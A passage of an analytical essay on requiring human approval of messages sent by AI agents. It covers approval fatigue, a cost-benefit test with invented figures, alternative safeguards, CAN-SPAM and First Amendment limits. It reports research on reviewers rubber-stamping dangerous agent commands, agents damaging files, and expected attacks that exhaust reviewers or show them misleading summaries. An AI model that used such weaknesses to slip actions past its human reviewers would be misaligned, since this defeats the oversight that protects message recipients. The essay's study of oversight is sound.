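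Unions have a different reason to want human review. The Social Science Research Council describes "human in the loop" provisions as a significant new trend in industry-specific bills, and says labour advocates regard them as vital protection against job losses. A union may therefore see a reviewer's job as a benefit of approval, even though the business has to pay the reviewer's wages.

### Objections and replies

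The most obvious objection is volume. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that the technology would "slow to a crawl" if a person had to review every decision. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale.

The usual answer is to have a person review only the critical messages, which requires a way to identify them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* classes sending an email as a basic task, like opening a website, but notes that an email could be critical if it leaks company secrets. Sorting messages by recipient and attachment would work better than treating all emails alike, and it is practical because software can recognise a court's address much more easily than it can tell whether a sentence is true.

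Developers already sort actions in a similar way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", procedures that let coding agents work without step-by-step prompting. Of these loops, 36 per cent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected a live system.

Approval also causes delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that bottlenecks give organisations a reason to reduce oversight, and proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. An agent organising a conference could wait for permission to email a speaker while it continued to compare hotels. This would save the agent time, but the recipient would wait just as long. A customer who asks for help on Friday evening might wait until Monday for a reply that the agent wrote in seconds. Urgent warnings would need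 an exemption or a reviewer on duty at night.

A third objection is that people approve without paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the agent's ordinary permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

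The experiment is good evidence that long runs of approval requests wear people down, but it probably exaggerates how careless an office worker would be with letters. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the results to justify removing the requests.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. The gap is consistent with people looking harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Requiring approval for fewer messages might therefore help reviewers stay attentive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They also warn that long use of AI weakens the skills reviewers need, which would be a problem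 even if requests were rare.

Even attentive approvers may lack the facts they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do; at least six reports involved both problems. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, but a summary can also mislead. According to the Singapore Consensus document, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Approvers should therefore see the message itself as well as any summary.

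Finally, careful businesses may lose out to competitors that skip approval. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that companies have strong economic incentives to avoid paying supervisors. This is a problem for voluntary approval, but it is also a reason to require approval by law, since every domestic competitor would then bear the same cost. A law would do less about senders abroad, and some companies would comply by paying people to approve messages without reviewing them.

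### When approval is worth its cost

These arguments can be combined into a simple test, which is an analytical aid and not a rule that anyone has adopted. Approval is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *D*,

where *p* is the share of messages that are bad, *c* is the share of bad messages that the reviewer catches, *H* is the average harm from each bad message, *R* is the cost of reviewing one message, and *D* is the cost of delaying it. If reviewers also stop good messages by mistake, the cost of those errors belongs on the right-hand side.

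Weitekamp and MacLellan (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used a related calculation to decide when an agent should pause for its user. Their model weighs the time the user spends on checks against the time spent finding and repairing errors later. In their study of 48 participants, 81 per cent preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with checks during the task. A test for messages also has to count harm to recipients, which this model leaves out.

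Consider a business with two kinds of message. All the figures are invented.

| | Routine appointment notices | Messages to police, courts or the press |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| Share that are bad | 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Average harm of a bad message | $20 | $5,000 |
| Review cost per message | 20 cents (20 seconds at $36 an hour) | $15 (10 minutes at $90 an hour) |
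| Delay cost per message | 5 cents | $10 |
| Total cost of approval a day | $500 | $500 |

Suppose that reviewers catch 60 per cent of bad messages. For each notice, approval prevents harm worth

0.005 × 0.6 × $20 = 6 cents,

which is much less than the 25 cents it costs. For each message to the police, courts or the press, it prevents harm worth

0.05 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $150,

which is six times the $25 it costs. For the same $500 a day, the business prevents $120 of harm by reviewing the notices and $3,000 by reviewing the other messages.

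The answer can change as the catch rate falls. The two lowest rates in this table are only illustrations, because they come from Anthropic's experiment, which tested coding commands.

| Share of bad messages caught | Harm prevented per notice (cost: 25 cents) | Harm prevented per message to police, courts or the press (cost: $25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10 cents | $250 |
| 60 per cent | 6 cents | $150 |
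| 13.6 per cent | 1.4 cents | $34 |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 cents | $12.50 |

Having a person approve every notice would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught every bad one. For the other messages, approval is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than 10 per cent of the bad ones. A reviewer as tired as Anthropic's testers were after 50 requests would catch less than that. The business should then try to restore the reviewer's attention before it abandons approval, because raising the catch rate from 5 to 60 per cent would prevent another $137.50 of harm per message.

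An automated check could also change the result. If software first blocked 89 per cent of the bad messages to police, courts and the press, a person who caught 60 per cent of the rest would prevent only about $17 of harm per message, less than the $25 cost. In Anthropic's experiment, the software missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those. But a check designed for dangerous commands might not recognise a false accusation in a polite letter.

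Rare disasters are the main weakness of any calculation based on averages. If one notice in a million caused $1 million of harm, that would add $1 to the expected harm of each notice, and review with a 60 per cent catch rate would be worthwhile. At 2,000 notices a day, such a disaster would happen about once every 500 working days. That rate seems implausible for notices about dental check-ups, but the dentist's figures would not suit a hospital that sends notices about cancer treatment.

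The test also helps explain why a sender might skip approval that society would want. Suppose the business would pay for only $500 of the $5,000 harm from a bad message, and other people would bear the rest. Approval would then save the business only $15 per message and cost it $25. A law requiring approval could correct this, but so could a law that made senders pay for all the harm they caused, which would leave them free to choose a cheaper safeguard.

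On these figures, the broad duty would waste a lot of effort, while the narrow one would be worthwhile if reviewers stayed alert. The real figures could be quite different, and the share of bad messages is especially hard to know in advance.

### Other safeguards for messages

A business can control an agent's messages without having a person approve each one. Every alternative lets some faults through.

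| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved template | Bad wording | Wrong details in the blanks |
| Limits on recipients and volume | Mass mailings and messages to strangers | False statements to permitted recipients |
| Delay during which someone can cancel | Mistakes that someone notices quickly | Mistakes when nobody is watching |
| Sampling afterwards | Further copies of a repeated fault | The first bad messages and most isolated errors |
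| Recipient consent | Unwanted contact | False or mistaken content |
| Opt-out | Further unwanted messages | The first message from each sender |

Templates suit the appointment notices best. Reading all 2,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 11 hours a day, but a manager could approve one template in 10 minutes and have software check each name and time against the appointment book. A template would be much less useful for a letter to a court, because the facts differ each time.

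Limits on recipients and volume work best when the agent cannot ignore them. For higher-risk actions, IMDA suggests building fixed rules into the system instead of relying on instructions to the model. The clinic's email software could block emails to any address that does not belong to a patient with an appointment, and stop sending after 2,200 notices in a day. This would prevent the agent from writing to a patient's employer, though it could still send a patient the wrong time.

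*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests notifying the user before a medium-risk action and allowing time to cancel, for example 30 seconds. This suits a person at a screen who sends a few emails. The clinic's agent would send a notice about every 14 seconds over an eight-hour day, so nobody could keep up. Preparing the notices overnight and releasing them at 10 a.m. would give the staff time to notice that every appointment time was wrong by an hour.

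Such a delay lets the message go out if nobody acts, while an approval requirement holds it back. IMDA recommends blocking the action by default when human supervisors can't be reached. Blocking is safer for a letter to the police, but it would be a nuisance for a reminder about tomorrow's check-up.

Sampling afterwards works best against repeated faults, as with the brokerage's fund notes. If 200 of a day's 2,000 notices give the wrong address for a clinic, an employee who reads 40 of the 2,000 at random has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only the usual 10 notices are faulty, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

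Consent, as under the TCPA, is about whether people want to hear from the sender at all. Congress chose a weaker protection for commercial email in the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets a business send marketing emails without asking first, but requires every email to explain how to opt out. The business must honour an opt-out within 10 business days, according to the FTC, which enforces the Act. The business may let people choose which categories of email to stop, but it must include an option to stop all its marketing.

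The Act also prohibits false sender details and misleading subject lines, and requires each marketing email to disclose that it is an advertisement and include a postal address. These rules also apply to email between businesses. Penalties can reach $53,088 for each unlawful email. If the bookkeeper described earlier had her agent email 200 sales leads without a way to opt out, the theoretical maximum would be about $10.6 million. Hiring a marketing company would not remove her responsibility, because the law can hold responsible both the company that sends an email and the business the email promotes.

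The Act would do little about most other messages agents send. It exempts from most of its requirements emails about an existing transaction, such as a receipt or a recall notice, though their routing information must still be truthful. It probably did not cover the thank-you email to Rob Pike, because that email advertised nothing.

An opt-out also works only after the first message has arrived. When people had to write sales emails themselves, the work limited how many strangers they could contact. If 300 businesses each have an agent send one personal-looking email to the same programmer, that programmer may have to opt out 300 times, even if every business obeys the law.

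### The First Amendment and private rules

A US law requiring approval would also have to comply with the First Amendment. According to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, freedom of speech at the founding meant in part freedom from "prior restraints", or government limits on speech before publication. An approval requirement would be milder than a censor's licence, because the sender's own approver would make the decision instead of an official. But the sender still could not speak until someone had completed a step that the government required.

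The First Amendment may protect messages sent by AI agents even if software has no right to free speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the public has a right to receive information, whatever its origin. Coleman (2026), in testimony for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that people who communicate through AI have the same protection as people who use other tools. Both groups campaign for free expression, but Coleman's argument is hard to dismiss when an agent sends a letter that its user asked for.

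New York legislators considered requiring this kind of review for journalism. An early version of the FAIR News Act, introduced in the State Senate, would have required that news created wholly or in material part by generative AI be reviewed before publication by a human worker with the authority to approve, reject or change it. Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) shows union support for this requirement. Legislators then removed it, and the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), only requires a label on content that AI substantially created.

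The legislature passed the labelling bill in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She wrote that its "one-size-fits-all approach" might present constitutional problems (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

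Even requiring the label may be unconstitutional. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, argues that courts would apply strict scrutiny and that the word "substantially" is too vague for a newsroom to know when the law applies. Calvert also cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court protected newspapers' editorial judgment. That precedent seems even more relevant to compulsory review, because the state would be telling newspapers how to edit.

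Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means. A court applied that test when it struck down a California law on AI-generated election content, as AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains. A broad duty to have a person approve messages would probably fail the test if a court applied it, because templates, sending limits and opt-outs would burden speech less. Legislators could not easily defend the duty by pointing to the risk of falsehoods, because even false political speech has strong constitutional protection, as Stewart and Littau (2026) find in *The Right to Lie with AI?*.

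A narrow duty might cover only messages to the police, courts and the press, for which approval seems most worthwhile. But these include complaints against officials and tips to journalists, which the First Amendment strongly protects. Approval would be a light burden if users could give it themselves, since it is reasonable to expect people to read a letter to a court before an agent sends it for them. It would be a much heavier burden for a campaign group that wanted to send 5,000 individual letters to newspapers.

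Congress would have more freedom to require approval of advertisements. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that commercial speech has fewer protections than political, artistic or editorial speech.

FINRA's approval rule is easier to defend for that reason, since most of what principals must approve promotes a product or service. FINRA is also a private body, while the First Amendment restricts the government. This second distinction only partly holds, because federal law makes most brokerages join FINRA and the SEC must approve its rules. But those firms chose to enter a licensed business that handles other people's money. A general law on AI agents would also apply to newspapers, charities and people who use an agent to answer their email.

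Developers and email providers can require approval without raising the same constitutional question, as long as the government doesn't make them do it. Ongage already requires approval for its customers. Customers who find this annoying can switch to a competitor that doesn't require it.
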